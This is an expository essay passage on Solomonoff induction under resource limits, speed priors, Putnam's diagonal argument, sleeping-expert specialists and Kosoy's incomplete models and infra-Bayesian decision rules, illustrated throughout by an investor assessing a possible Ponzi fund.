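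That number also depends on the universal machine. Switching machines can change the ideal reasoner's loss by a constant, and Hutter's example of a reasonable constant was 100 bits. This makes little difference for a million generated bits, where the logical part would still be above 99.8%. But an investor's entire uncertainty about Bankman is less than 1 bit, so the choice of machine could make that uncertainty almost all logical or almost all empirical. So although the division is fairly robust for long records, it is nearly meaningless for a single question unless there is some independent reason to prefer one machine.

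The ideal reasoner's loss on everything a person has observed is also hard to measure. We can set an upper limit by compressing the record. If a program of 1,000 bits compresses it to 50,000 bits, the ideal reasoner loses no more than about 51,000. But a theorem Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which Finzi and colleagues cite, restricts the lower limits we can prove. For any formal system there is a number L such that the system can't prove, of any particular string, that its shortest program is longer than L bits. L is often no more than a few thousand. The ideal reasoner's loss on a string is at most slightly more than the length of its shortest program, so nobody can prove that the ideal reasoner would lose more than a few thousand bits on a particular record, even a record of a million coin tosses.

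We can still be confident about the coin, because fewer than one in a million records of fair tosses can be shortened by 20 bits or more. But this confidence comes from knowing that a fair coin produced the record. A lifetime of observations comes from the universe, and how far a record of them can be shortened depends on unsettled physics. Finzi and colleagues suggest that simple programs might reproduce natural data by simulating the basic laws of physics, though running them would probably take more computation than any physical observer could have. If so, an ideal reasoner might lose very little over a lifetime, and nearly all human uncertainty would be logical. But if quantum events happen by chance, each one that affects what a person sees adds to the ideal reasoner's loss, as a coin toss does.

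A total in bits may not be the right test anyway. When Finzi and colleagues measured a collection of small images, more than 99% of the information was effectively random for their models, mainly because of the exact pixel values. People also see a great deal of detail that nobody tries to predict. The commenter claimed only that almost all *relevant* uncertainty is logical, and log loss counts a bit about a pixel's brightness the same as a bit about whether someone's savings are safe. We could restrict the measure to questions people care about, but the result would then depend on which questions we selected, and the commenter didn't suggest a neutral way to select them. The claim would be true for mathematical problems, for example, and false for card games.

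## Solomonoff induction with limits on time and length

Solomonoff's method requires the output of infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. The simplest repair is to ignore every program above a certain length and stop any that exceeds a time limit. This makes the method computable, and so the first candidate for a formal account of the hypotheses a bounded reasoner can use.

Even a tight limit leaves far too many programs to run. A hundred bits can hold about twelve characters of text, far fewer than a model of Bernie Bankman's fund would need. Yet there are 2^100 strings of exactly 100 bits, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and any of them might be a program. A computer running 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need about 40 billion years to run each string for a million steps, which is about three times the age of the universe.

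### Charging for running time

A fixed time limit treats a program that needs one step too many in the same way as a program that never finishes. The mathematician Leonid Levin devised a more gradual penalty. If a program p prints the data x in t steps, its cost is

ℓ(p) + log₂ t,

and Kt(x) is the lowest cost of any program that prints x. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as adding one bit to the program. A 20-bit program that takes 2^30 steps, or about a billion, has a cost of 50. A 35-bit program that takes 2^10 steps has a cost of 45, so it does better by this measure despite being longer.

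A program's length and running time also determine how soon a systematic search finds it. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a search algorithm called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, every program p whose length ℓ(p) is at most i bits starts from the beginning and runs for 2^(i − ℓ(p)) steps. In phase 3, for example, each of the two 1-bit strings gets 4 steps, each of the four 2-bit strings gets 2, and each of the eight 3-bit strings gets 1. Each length gets 8 steps in total, so the phase takes 24. In phase 4, all these strings get twice as many steps, and the sixteen 4-bit strings get one step each.

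A program first prints x in the earliest phase whose number is at least the program's cost. The 35-bit program prints x in phase 45, and the 20-bit program in phase 50. Phase i takes i × 2^i steps, so the first 50 phases take about 10^17 steps, which the supercomputer can run in a tenth of a second. It would need about eight million years to run the first 100 phases.

In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used FAST to define the speed prior, which gives low probability to data that no program can print quickly. Filan and his co-authors propose a simpler variant, which divides each program's Solomonoff weight by its running time:

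S(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x) over the programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x.

On the toy machine, B (weight 1/8) and C (weight 1/16) both fit the data 010, but B prints 1 next and C prints 0. Suppose B takes 32 steps to print four symbols and C takes 8. Dividing each weight by the number of steps gives 1/256 for B and 1/128 for C, so 0 is now twice as probable as 1, the reverse of Solomonoff's forecast.

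The penalty also deals with program E, which prints a 1 only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Mathematicians have checked the even numbers up to 4 × 10^18 without finding one, so E would need more than 10^18 steps to print a 1, and its weight of 1/64 would shrink to less than 10^(−19). A reasoner who uses this prior can make a good forecast without settling the conjecture, which is an advantage over Solomonoff's method.

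### How well the speed prior predicts

Dividing by the running time does little harm to the forecasts. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the first n observations in n² steps. It contributes 2^(−1,000)/n² to S, so the total log loss of the forecasts is at most 1,000 + 2 log₂ n bits. For a million observations, this bound is about 1,040 bits, compared with 1,000 bits without the time penalty.

Filan and colleagues prove that the number of wrong guesses grows only with the logarithm of n for any sequence that some program can print in polynomial time. They also prove a weaker bound for noisy sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. The errors beyond those made by someone who knows the source grow no faster than √(n log n). Nobody has proved such a bound for Schmidhuber's original version, which in effect counts a program's length twice, so random bits take twice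 as many bits to encode. Filan and colleagues suspect that it has no such bound.

Computing these priors is much harder. On a record of n bits, their procedure for Schmidhuber's version can take about 2^(2n) steps, ignoring smaller factors, or about 10^30 steps for 50 bits. Their own version can take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. The number 2^(2^10), for example, has 309 digits.

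Schmidhuber's version, the speed prior, needs only polynomial time if a fast program produces the data. But the step count derived in the proof includes a factor of 2^(2ℓ), where ℓ is the length of that program. For a 100-bit program the factor is about 10^60, so the term "polynomial time" is misleading about what is feasible in practice. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) therefore uses a finite version with a fixed program length, and states that this version is not guaranteed to converge to the full speed prior.

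### What the limits lose

Solomonoff's convergence bound assumes that some program on the list computes the source of the data. A cap on the programs' running time or length may exclude that program. The world that produces an investor's observations almost certainly does more computation than the investor can, and in that case the bound no longer applies.

A comparison with the best program on the list still holds. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, considers programs of a fixed length with caps on running time and memory. Each program receives an input, such as a picture, and gives a probability to a yes-or-no label. Bushnaq proves that for every program q in the class

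total expected log loss of the capped method ≤ shortest description of q + total expected log loss of q.

Suppose q has a 1,000-bit description and loses 0.05 bits more per observation than someone who knows the true source. Over a million observations, the capped method could lose up to 51,000 bits more than that person. The 1,000 bits are fixed, but the other 50,000 grow with the number of observations. How well the method predicts therefore depends on whether the class contains a good predictor. Bushnaq observes that people find efficient predictors for many real problems, and admits that he doesn't know why.

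The choice of universal machine also matters more when time is limited. One machine can imitate another, but a program that takes t steps on the original machine may take around t log t steps on the imitator. A program that just meets the time limit on one machine can therefore exceed it on another.

*More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* points out a more immediate difficulty. If programs must still reproduce all the data exactly, finding even one that fits as much data as a person has is too hard. Listing the exceptions to a rule that holds 99% of the time takes 81 bits per 1,000 observations, so under a 100-bit cap, no program that lists them can fit much more than 1,200 observations. If no other program fits either, the forecast is zero divided by zero.

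Programs that output probabilities, as Bushnaq's do, can treat the exceptions as noise. But people also ignore most of what they see and use models they know to be wrong in detail. The post uses two cellular automata to illustrate why this can work. The simple one predicts how the densities of black and white cells will compare in different regions of the complicated one, though it can't predict the individual cells. A commenter on the post adds that a limited reasoner who models irrelevant details has fewer resources left for the relevant ones. Solomonoff's method has no resource limits, so it gives no guidance on which details to leave out.

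The length penalty also goes wrong unless the reasoner can find the shortest programs. Suppose theories X and Y both fit the data, and their shortest programs have 100 and 120 bits. Solomonoff's weights favour X by 2^20, or about a million to one. A reasoner who can't search every program might know only a 400-bit program for X and a 130-bit program for Y. The same penalty then favours Y by 2^270, or about 10^81 to one. These odds depend on how concisely somebody coded each theory, which isn't evidence about the world.

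A program that just stores the data can even look better than any theory. Printing a 5,000-bit record from a list takes a program only a little longer than 5,000 bits, which outweighs every theory whose best known program is much longer. A possible remedy is to compare the known programs with the shortest ones on small problems, where we can search exhaustively, and correct for the average excess length. But this doesn't help if the excess varies a lot across theories, as it does between X and Y.

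### Putnam's diagonal argument

No choice of limits can preserve Solomonoff's full guarantee, because no computable method can learn every computable sequence. Putnam published the argument for this in 1963 as part of a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, a special case of Carnap's methods, shows how the proof works. After n symbols, of which k were 1s, the rule gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). To build a sequence that defeats the rule, we always write the symbol it makes less probable, or 0 if the two are equally probable. The probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so we write 0. It falls to 1/3, so we write 1. It returns to 1/2, so we write 0, and then falls to 2/5, so we write 1. The result is 010101…, a simple alternating pattern, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct symbol a probability above 1/2, so its log loss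 is at least 1 bit on every symbol.

Adding program B, which prints 010101…, to the method would fix this failure. But the improved method would still be computable, so we could use its forecasts to build another sequence that it predicts badly.

The argument also works under time limits. If a method runs in polynomial time, a polynomial-time program can generate a sequence that defeats it. Filan and colleagues use this to prove that neither speed prior is computable in polynomial time, since both learn every deterministic sequence that can be computed in polynomial time. A method that learns every sequence within a resource limit of this kind must itself exceed that limit. In 1989 Vladimir Vovk avoided the difficulty by fixing a polynomial limit in advance. His method runs in polynomial time and learns sources within that limit, but it can fail to learn sources that need a higher one.

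A computer can approximate the value of Solomonoff's universal prior M from below, but Sterkenburg gives a simple proof that no computer can approximate M's forecasts in this way. Suppose one could. It could then write 1s until it establishes that the forecast for another 1 is above one half, write a 0, and repeat this forever. The forecast must rise above one half each time, because any finite record followed by endless 1s is a computable sequence, and M is guaranteed to learn every computable sequence. So the procedure never gets stuck, and the sequence it produces is computable. But M gives each of the infinitely many 0s in that sequence a probability below one half, so it fails to learn a computable sequence, which contradicts the guarantee.

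Anyone who uses the approximations also has to decide when to stop and make a forecast. If a computable rule determines when to stop, Putnam's original argument applies. If no computable rule does, nobody can carry out the method. Sterkenburg (2018) therefore concludes in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that the attempt to escape Putnam's argument fails.

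### The dilemma about approximation

Two common complaints about Solomonoff induction are that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary and that nobody can compute the forecasts. Defenders reply that forecasts from different machines almost surely converge as data accumulate, and that computable methods can approximate them. In the journal *Philosophy of Science*, the philosopher Sven Neth argued that nobody can rely on both replies at once, because the approximations need not converge with one another.

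Putnam's argument implies that every computable method gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence, which can differ between methods. Laplace's rule gives zero to 010101…, but a method that includes program B does not. If both methods are given this sequence, the second becomes almost certain of the next symbol while the first stays near one half, however much data they share. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved more generally that if one method gives positive probability to an event that another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to their disagreement growing towards the maximum.

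Defenders could accept only approximations that rule out the same computable sequences. These approximations would converge, but they would all share substantive assumptions about which computable sequences can occur. Solomonoff's prior was attractive largely because it seemed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

Another reply is that a reasoner can adopt Solomonoff's prior and use the approximations only as tools for calculation, as engineers use 3.14159 for pi. Neth doubts that a physical reasoner, whose behaviour seems to be computable, can have an uncomputable prior. The comparison with pi also fails in practice, because engineers know how large their error is, while nobody can generally tell how far a capped forecast is from Solomonoff's.

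The most modest reply is that the ideal is only a standard. Sterkenburg compares this view to ideal epistemology, in which philosophers study norms that limited people can approach but never satisfy. He objects that the standard excludes almost nothing. For any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and limits under which the machine imitates only that method, so the method counts as an approximation. The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction therefore amounts to little more than "include as many hypotheses as possible".

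This objection also weakens a common argument for particular methods. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) appeals to the fact that computable functions can approximate M increasingly well. They cannot approximate M's forecasts in the same sense, and a method can qualify as an approximation too easily for that to be much of a reason to use it.

Neth and Sterkenburg seem right that no computable method has Solomonoff's universality, but Bushnaq's bound doesn't depend on it. The bound guarantees that, at every finite time, a capped method does nearly as well as any program in its class that has a short description. This may be more useful to a bounded reasoner than a guarantee about the infinite future, though it doesn't settle which class to use.

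### Garrabrant's three levels

Scott Garrabrant, who worked on the Benford test, asked what the correct analogue of Solomonoff induction is for a reasoner with limited resources. In his version, a program E answers a numbered series of yes-or-no questions, and the reasoner must assign a probability to each answer within a time limit that grows quickly from one question to the next. Garrabrant compares the reasoner's forecasts with those of other programs that have somewhat less time. He distinguishes three levels of difficulty.

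1. **The earlier answers are available.** E may be too slow for the reasoner to compute the present answer in time, but the reasoner can compute all the earlier ones. Garrabrant considered this level almost solved.
2. **The answers may come very late.** E always finishes eventually, but when the reasoner reaches question 1,000, it may know the answers only to the first ten. Garrabrant reported that one of the most valuable properties achievable at level 1 is provably impossible here.
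3. **Some answers never come.** E may run forever on some questions, and only the forecasts on the others count. This covers mathematics if E searches for a proof or a disproof of each sentence, because some sentences have neither.

Garrabrant cared most about the mathematical case. The speed prior assumes that each observation arrives before the next forecast, so it addresses a problem closer to level 1. An investor is often at level 2, because they may have to judge hundreds of funds before learning whether the first was honest. Logical induction, which Garrabrant later developed with colleagues, is designed for sentences whose proofs may arrive late or never.

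### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) prove that if an approximation's expected total log loss, averaged over sources drawn from the prior, exceeds the ideal method's by at most η bits, then its extra squared error, averaged in the same way, is at most a constant times η. For a particular source μ, however, the extra squared error can be as large as a constant times η × 2^K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ.

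The proof uses an approximation that fails only in rare circumstances. Suppose a source always begins with a string to which the ideal method gives a probability of 2^(−30), or about one in a billion, and that about a million of the ideal forecasts after this string are replaced with coin tosses. Because the ideal method gives the string such a low probability, the expected loss from the replacement is only about 0.001 bits. But if the data come from that source, those forecasts are all bad, with a total squared error of about half a million. If the source's shortest program has 30 bits, the ideal method's total would be at most about 21.

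Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models can do well on average but badly in rare situations. A bounded reasoner who lives in only one world faces the same risk. A good average is reassuring only if that world is fairly typical of the prior, and the reasoner can't check this by looking at the others.

A second result concerns sequences that are only partly predictable. In 00 11 00 00 11 00…, every second bit repeats the one before it, but the other bits may follow no computable rule. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's errors on the predictable bits tend to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, show that the sum of these errors can still be infinite for some patterns. The sum of their squares is finite, with a limit that grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's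 program. (Errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on behave this way: their sum is infinite, but their squares sum to about 1.64.)

If a computable rule classifies strings as 0 or 1 and its program runs within a fixed time limit, the bound on the squared errors grows only polynomially with the program's length. For a 100-bit program, this could lower the bound from about 10^30 to 10,000. Judging by the proven bounds, rules that run quickly are therefore easier to learn. But the forecasts in these theorems still come from Solomonoff's method, which is uncomputable.

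A bounded reasoner is also part of the world it predicts. This makes Putnam's construction a practical danger, because a rival who can read an investor's forecasts could always do the opposite of what the investor predicts. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that contains the agent, and simpler universes get more weight.

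Such agents can predict one another reliably only if each includes the true universe, with all the agents in it, among its hypotheses. Meulemans and his co-authors achieve this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the device. It answers at random where a definite answer would make itself false. This removes the artificial boundary between a reasoner and the world. But no real reasoner has a reflective oracle, and they offer the theory as a possible gold standard, so it doesn't reduce the need for computation.

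### How limited programs meet the six requirements

Limited programs do best on the requirement that new hypotheses can enter and earn credit. Raising the limits adds programs to the vote. Each new program has to account for the whole record, so old data can count in its favour. Longer programs get less weight, which discourages programs tailored to fit the data. Unlike human hypotheses, however, programs enter according to their length and speed. An investor thinks of a Ponzi scheme because the payments look suspiciously regular.

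The forecasts also change as the limits rise, even without new data, so the approach partly allows for consequences discovered later. But a program that hasn't finished doesn't affect the forecast, and the method doesn't assign credences to what it might print. A mathematician can assign a credence of 1/230 to the claim that a hundred-digit number is prime before testing it. An investor who hasn't yet worked out how fast deposits must grow needs a similar credence about the fund, which limits on running time don't provide.

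Removing the limits on time and length restores Solomonoff's ideal, but nobody can say how close a given forecast is to the ideal one. The approach fits the available computation only in the sense that every calculation eventually ends, which hardly helps a reasoner who would need 40 billion years to finish and has to decide before then.

With a time limit, Rice's theorem is no longer an obstacle to treating ordinary hypotheses as overlapping sets of programs. But someone would still have to solve the problem of recognising a fund in a program's output, and for an enormous number of programs.

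The approach most clearly fails the requirement of silence, which lets a hypothesis give no probability to some observations. Bushnaq's programs needn't predict their inputs, but they must give a probability to every label. "Bankman runs a Ponzi scheme" gives no definite probability to most observations, so it can't be one of the programs whose predictions are combined. Requiring complete forecasts can also keep a method with a limited list of programs from learning a simple pattern in the even-numbered bits when the odd-numbered bits are too hard for it to predict.

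## Hypotheses that predict only some observations

When every hypothesis must predict every bit of a sequence, Bayes' rule gives each one a single score, even if it predicts the even-numbered bits well and the odd-numbered bits poorly. An example adapted from an online discussion of Solomonoff's prior shows how much this can reduce predictive accuracy.

### A mixture that fails on the even bits

Suppose every bit is a 1. Hypothesis P assigns a 1 probability 0.99 on even bits and 0.4 on odd bits. Hypothesis H assigns a 1 probability 1 on odd bits and 0.5 on even bits. Someone who used P for the even bits and H for the odd bits would have a total log loss of only 1.45 bits over the first 100 pairs.

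Bayes' rule instead weights P and H by the probability each gives to all the bits, both odd and even. P gives each pair of bits a probability of 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396, and H gives it 0.5, so each pair multiplies the weight of P relative to H by 0.792. If they start with equal weights, P has about 10^(−10) times the weight of H after 100 pairs. The combined forecast for the next even bit is then 0.5, even though P gave every earlier even bit a probability of 0.99. The total log loss is 101 bits, only one more than the loss of H, so it meets the usual guarantee even though H does no better than chance on the even bits.

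H could also do harm. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to a 0 on every seventh even bit. This false forecast cuts H's weight relative to P by a factor of about 4 over that pair, but the next six pairs multiply that relative weight by slightly more than 4. H can therefore repeat the false forecast forever and still dominate the mixture.

The problem arises because no hypothesis on the list is right about both kinds of bit. Adding one that copies P on even bits and H on odd bits would solve the problem. Solomonoff's list already includes all such combinations of computable parts, but a bounded reasoner can't list them all. For example, with ten subjects and ten rival hypotheses about each, there are only 100 hypotheses, but 10^10 ways to choose one for each subject.

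### Specialists

In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997) let hypotheses abstain. They call a forecaster that may abstain a specialist, and say it is awake when it makes a forecast and asleep when it doesn't. Specialists can be used, for example, to sort news articles into categories such as politics and sport. Each specialist is tied to a word and is awake only for articles that contain it. There may be around 100,000 such words, but only a small fraction of the specialists are awake for any one article.

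Every specialist starts with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The pool's forecast is the weighted average over the specialists that are awake:

pool's forecast = (sum of weight × forecast) / (sum of weights), over the awake specialists.

After the outcome, each awake specialist gets

new weight = old weight × (probability it gave to the outcome) / (probability the pool gave to the outcome),

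and sleeping specialists keep their old weights. As *MetaCURL* (2024) explains for a general version of this method, we can also treat a sleeping specialist as if it had copied the pool's forecast. The ratio in the update is then 1, so abstaining neither costs nor earns anything.

The guarantee follows in two lines. The update leaves the total weight of the awake specialists unchanged, so no weight can ever exceed 1. A specialist that starts with weight w can therefore gain at most a factor of 1/w over all the rounds in which it is awake, and taking logarithms gives

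pool's log loss while the specialist is awake ≤ specialist's log loss + log₂(1/w).

The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) defines regret for sleeping experts in the same way, counting only the rounds in which the expert was active. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2009) proves similar bounds for many scores other than log loss. For squared error and a thousand specialists with equal weights, the pool's total loss exceeds any one specialist's by at most about 3.5 over the rounds in which that specialist was active.

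We can add a specialist E to the example. E gives a 1 a probability of 0.99 on even bits and makes no prediction on odd bits. E, P and H each start with a weight of 1/3. The bound limits the pool's loss on the first 100 even bits to 1.45 + 1.58 = 3.03 bits. Only P and H make predictions on the odd bits, where the pool loses about 3.1 bits before H takes over. The total loss is about 6 bits instead of 101.

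After 100 pairs, E has nearly all the weight, H has less than one part in 10^28, and the forecast for the next even bit is 0.99. H still determines the forecast for odd bits, because E makes no forecast for them and H outweighs P by about 10^10 to one. H's false forecasts can no longer do lasting damage, because the weight H gains on odd bits comes only from P. However long the sequence, the other hypotheses' mistakes can make the pool's total loss on even bits at most 1.58 bits greater than E's.

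Freund and colleagues also compare the pool with teams of specialists that take turns. In the case of ten subjects, suppose each observation concerns one subject and wakes only the ten specialists on it. If all 100 specialists start with equal weights, the pool loses at most 10 × log₂ 10, or about 33 bits, more than the best team of ten, one for each subject. A Bayesian mixture of all 10^10 complete combinations has the same bound, but it has ten billion weights to update instead of 100.

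### What abstention costs

A weight in this system isn't a credence. H ends up with almost no weight although it predicts half the bits perfectly, and a specialist that never wakes keeps its starting weight forever. An investor who used specialists to forecast a fund's payments couldn't tell from their weights how likely Bernie Bankman is to be a crook.

The choice of when to abstain must also be restricted. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in twenty tosses, and somebody then proposes a specialist that is awake for exactly those ten tosses and predicts heads each time. If the reasoner scores it on the old record against a pool that gave heads 0.5, it gains a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, even though it reflects no knowledge of the coin. A penalty for the length of the rule would prevent this, because picking out those ten tosses from twenty takes about 17.5 bits and the specialist gains only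 10. The problem doesn't arise if specialists must decide whether to forecast before each outcome, as in the original method.

Averaging can also fail to combine the evidence of specialists who predict the same thing. Suppose an investor who would otherwise give fraud a probability of 0.5 consults two specialists. One knows that Bankman won't name his shares, the other that his returns are suspiciously smooth, and each gives fraud a probability of 0.7. Their weighted average is 0.7 whatever the weights. But if the two clues are independent both among frauds and among honest funds, the odds of fraud should be 7/3 × 7/3, or 49 to 9, which is a probability of about 0.84. The pool can do nearly as well as either specialist, but it can't multiply the odds this way unless it includes another specialist who has already done so.

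### Incomplete models

An awake specialist still has to give a complete forecast of the observation. Many ordinary hypotheses restrict an observation without forecasting it completely. For example, if each observation is a whole number from 0 to 3, someone might know that the next one will be odd but have no view on whether it will be 1 or 3.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2017) represents a hypothesis that predicts only some observations as a set of probability distributions, called an incomplete model. For "the next number is odd", the set contains every distribution that gives 0 and 2 no probability, however it divides the probability between 1 and 3. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. A complete hypothesis is a set with one member. The law of conservation of energy would be the set of all distributions in which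 the total energy never changes.

Unlike a set of weighted programs, an incomplete model has no internal weights, so it doesn't have to assign an observation a definite probability. Kosoy calls it a hybrid of ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty, which is named after the economist Frank Knight and means uncertainty that nobody has grounds for assigning probabilities to. In another of Kosoy's examples, which contains both, a sensor reports 0, 1 or 2, and with probability 0.3 it reports one of the three at random instead of the real state. Whatever the real state is, each report has a probability of at least 0.1.

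Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models there is a forecasting method that learns all the true ones. If the data come from a distribution in the set a model allows, then with probability 1 the forecasts get arbitrarily close to that set. This holds even if an adversary chooses among the set's distributions to make the forecasts look bad. Several incomplete models can be true at once, and the forecasts then converge to each of them. Suppose the possible numbers are 1, 2 and 3, and one model says that every number is odd while another says that every number is greater than 1. If both are true, the forecast probability of a 3 approaches 1. Averaging two specialists that divided their probability evenly between the numbers they allow would give 3 a probability of only one half, because each specialist would give it one half.

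The proof uses imaginary gamblers, an idea taken from the traders of logical induction. Suppose a true model predicts that every second bit repeats the bit before it, and the method gives a repeat a probability of only 0.7. A gambler can then pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the bit repeats, and gain 30 cents for certain. The method sets its forecasts so that no gambler who risks a limited amount can make an unlimited profit. Each forecast below 0.9 for such a repeat would let the gambler gain more than 10 cents, so the method can make only a finite number of them.

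This is the closest match so far to the claim "Bankman runs a Ponzi scheme", but the theorem is weak in two ways. It gives no rate of convergence, so a method could ignore a true model for the first trillion observations and still satisfy it. Kosoy also doesn't consider how much computation the method needs.

### Choosing by the worst case

An incomplete model doesn't always give an action a definite expected reward, so the usual advice to maximise expected reward doesn't apply. Kosoy, Alexander Appel and others have developed a theory of learning and decision called infra-Bayesianism, which uses the worst case instead:

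value of an action = the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set.

The reasoner chooses the action with the highest value. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines that pay 1 or nothing. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism sets both probabilities anew for each play. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the reasoner chooses the second machine, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4.

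A Bayesian needs a prior over the two ranges. A uniform prior also favours the second machine, whose average is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the first. A Bayesian who is certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 chooses the first. The experiment compares the infra-Bayesian agent only with Bayesians who are certain of a single corner of the allowed range, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that other priors are possible. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of prior can matter, but gives no reason to think that a sensible Bayesian would do badly.

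Learning creates a further problem for the worst-case rule. An urn like the one Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961 holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball, and the player wins if it is yellow. If it isn't, the player is told so and can still win by correctly guessing whether it is red or black. Before the draw, a plan to guess black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportion, while a plan to guess red could have a probability of winning as low as 1/3, so the player should plan to guess black. But once the player knows that the ball isn't yellow, the probability of black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and that of red from 1/3 to 1. The worst-case rule now favours red, so a player who follows it abandons the better plan.

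Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this reversal by keeping a record of what the player would have won in situations that didn't occur. For each possible proportion, it adds the probability that the ball was yellow to the probability of winning from here, without rescaling. Naming black then still has a value of 2/3 and naming red a value of 1/3. The drawback is that a bounded reasoner must keep track of rewards in situations it already knows are not real.

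### Learning which incomplete model is true

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies a reasoner who acts many times while learning which model is true. Each model assigns every action a set of distributions, and on each round an adversary picks any distribution from the true model's set. One example is a robot that works near people. Fixed probabilities describe well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but only a set of distributions can describe what the people will do.

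They measure regret against the best reward that the true model guarantees:

regret after T rounds = T × (highest worst-case value under the true model) − expected total reward.

For one large class of problems, they prove that regret grows roughly as √T. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and is about ten times smaller after 10,000 rounds than after 100. If several models are true, the reasoner must do nearly as well as the best guarantee that any of them gives, so the worst-case rule is less cautious than it first appears. For example, a reasoner that considers the hypothesis that a machine pays with probability 0.3 to 0.7 can still learn that it always pays with probability 0.7, if that hypothesis is also on the list.

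Their method isn't computationally efficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a special case in which a learner achieves the √T rate in polynomial time. An outcome is a list of numbers, and a hypothesis consists of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. For example, a hypothesis might require a fund's cash to grow on average by deposits minus withdrawals, without specifying how large these are. The learner starts with a region of possible outcomes based on what it has seen. It takes the action with the best worst case in that region, and enlarges the region when the averages fall outside it. It doesn't need to learn about possibilities that the adversary never uses.

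Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve them unless P equals NP. A hypothesis that leaves some observations unpredicted therefore isn't automatically easier to use, because its set of distributions may be easy to state while the worst distribution in the set is still hard to find.

They also explain why partial hypotheses matter when reasoners learn about one another. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may be outside it. If Alice and Bob both use strategies outside the class, both assumptions are false. A partial hypothesis can still be true of an opponent who is too complicated to describe completely.

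### Vagueness and caution

The vaguest incomplete model, the set of all distributions, is always true but predicts nothing. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) therefore counts vagueness as a kind of mistake. The paper uses a simpler setting, in which a hypothesis gives a set of possible results without probabilities. For example, physics limits where a car can be one second from now, but doesn't determine what the driver will do. The learner also predicts a set. It makes an overconfidence mistake if the result falls outside its set, and an underconfidence mistake if its set includes a result that the true hypothesis rules out.

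For every class of hypotheses, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N. Even a fixed limit can be high. Suppose there are 1,000 situations and 1,000 hypotheses, and each hypothesis predicts that the result is always 1 in a different situation and allows either 0 or 1 in all the others. A learner can then make up to 999 mistakes. If each of the 1,000 hypotheses instead predicts a single result in every situation, a learner that follows the majority of those not yet refuted makes fewer than ten.

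The difference arises because the learner never finds out about its underconfidence mistakes. If it allows both results in a situation where only 1 can occur, it just sees a 1. To avoid this mistake, it has to risk predicting that only 1 will occur, and each wrong prediction may eliminate only one hypothesis. These results also assume that one of the hypotheses is exactly true, which is a strong assumption for an investor's ideas about a fund.

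In a second experiment, Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. One arm of a machine paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also carried a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better, but treated whether the world was risky as Knightian uncertainty. The table gives the median regret relative to someone who knew the true world.

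| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian's prior for a risky world | Bayesian's regret | Infra-Bayesian's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The cautious agent does far better than a Bayesian that is confidently wrong. But in mostly safe worlds it loses 39.6, as much as choosing the poorer arm 99 times, while a Bayesian with an accurate prior loses 0.4. The comparison uses only these two extreme priors, so it doesn't show how an unsure Bayesian would have done. The agent is also very small, and Aryal and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept.

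An investor who applied the worst-case rule to every fund that might conceivably be a fraud would invest in none of them. Avoiding Bankman's fund may be right, but the rule would also exclude most pensions. When an investor has good reasons to think fraud is rare, ignoring those reasons wastes evidence. Infra-Bayesianism allows ordinary weights wherever the reasoner has grounds for them, so the difficulty is deciding which questions to leave open.

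### Specialists and incomplete models against the six requirements

| Requirement | Specialists | Incomplete models |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Yes, about whole observations | Yes, about any part of an observation |
| Overlap | Yes, but the pool only averages | Yes, and true models combine |
| Available computation | Yes, if the specialists are fast | Only in special cases |
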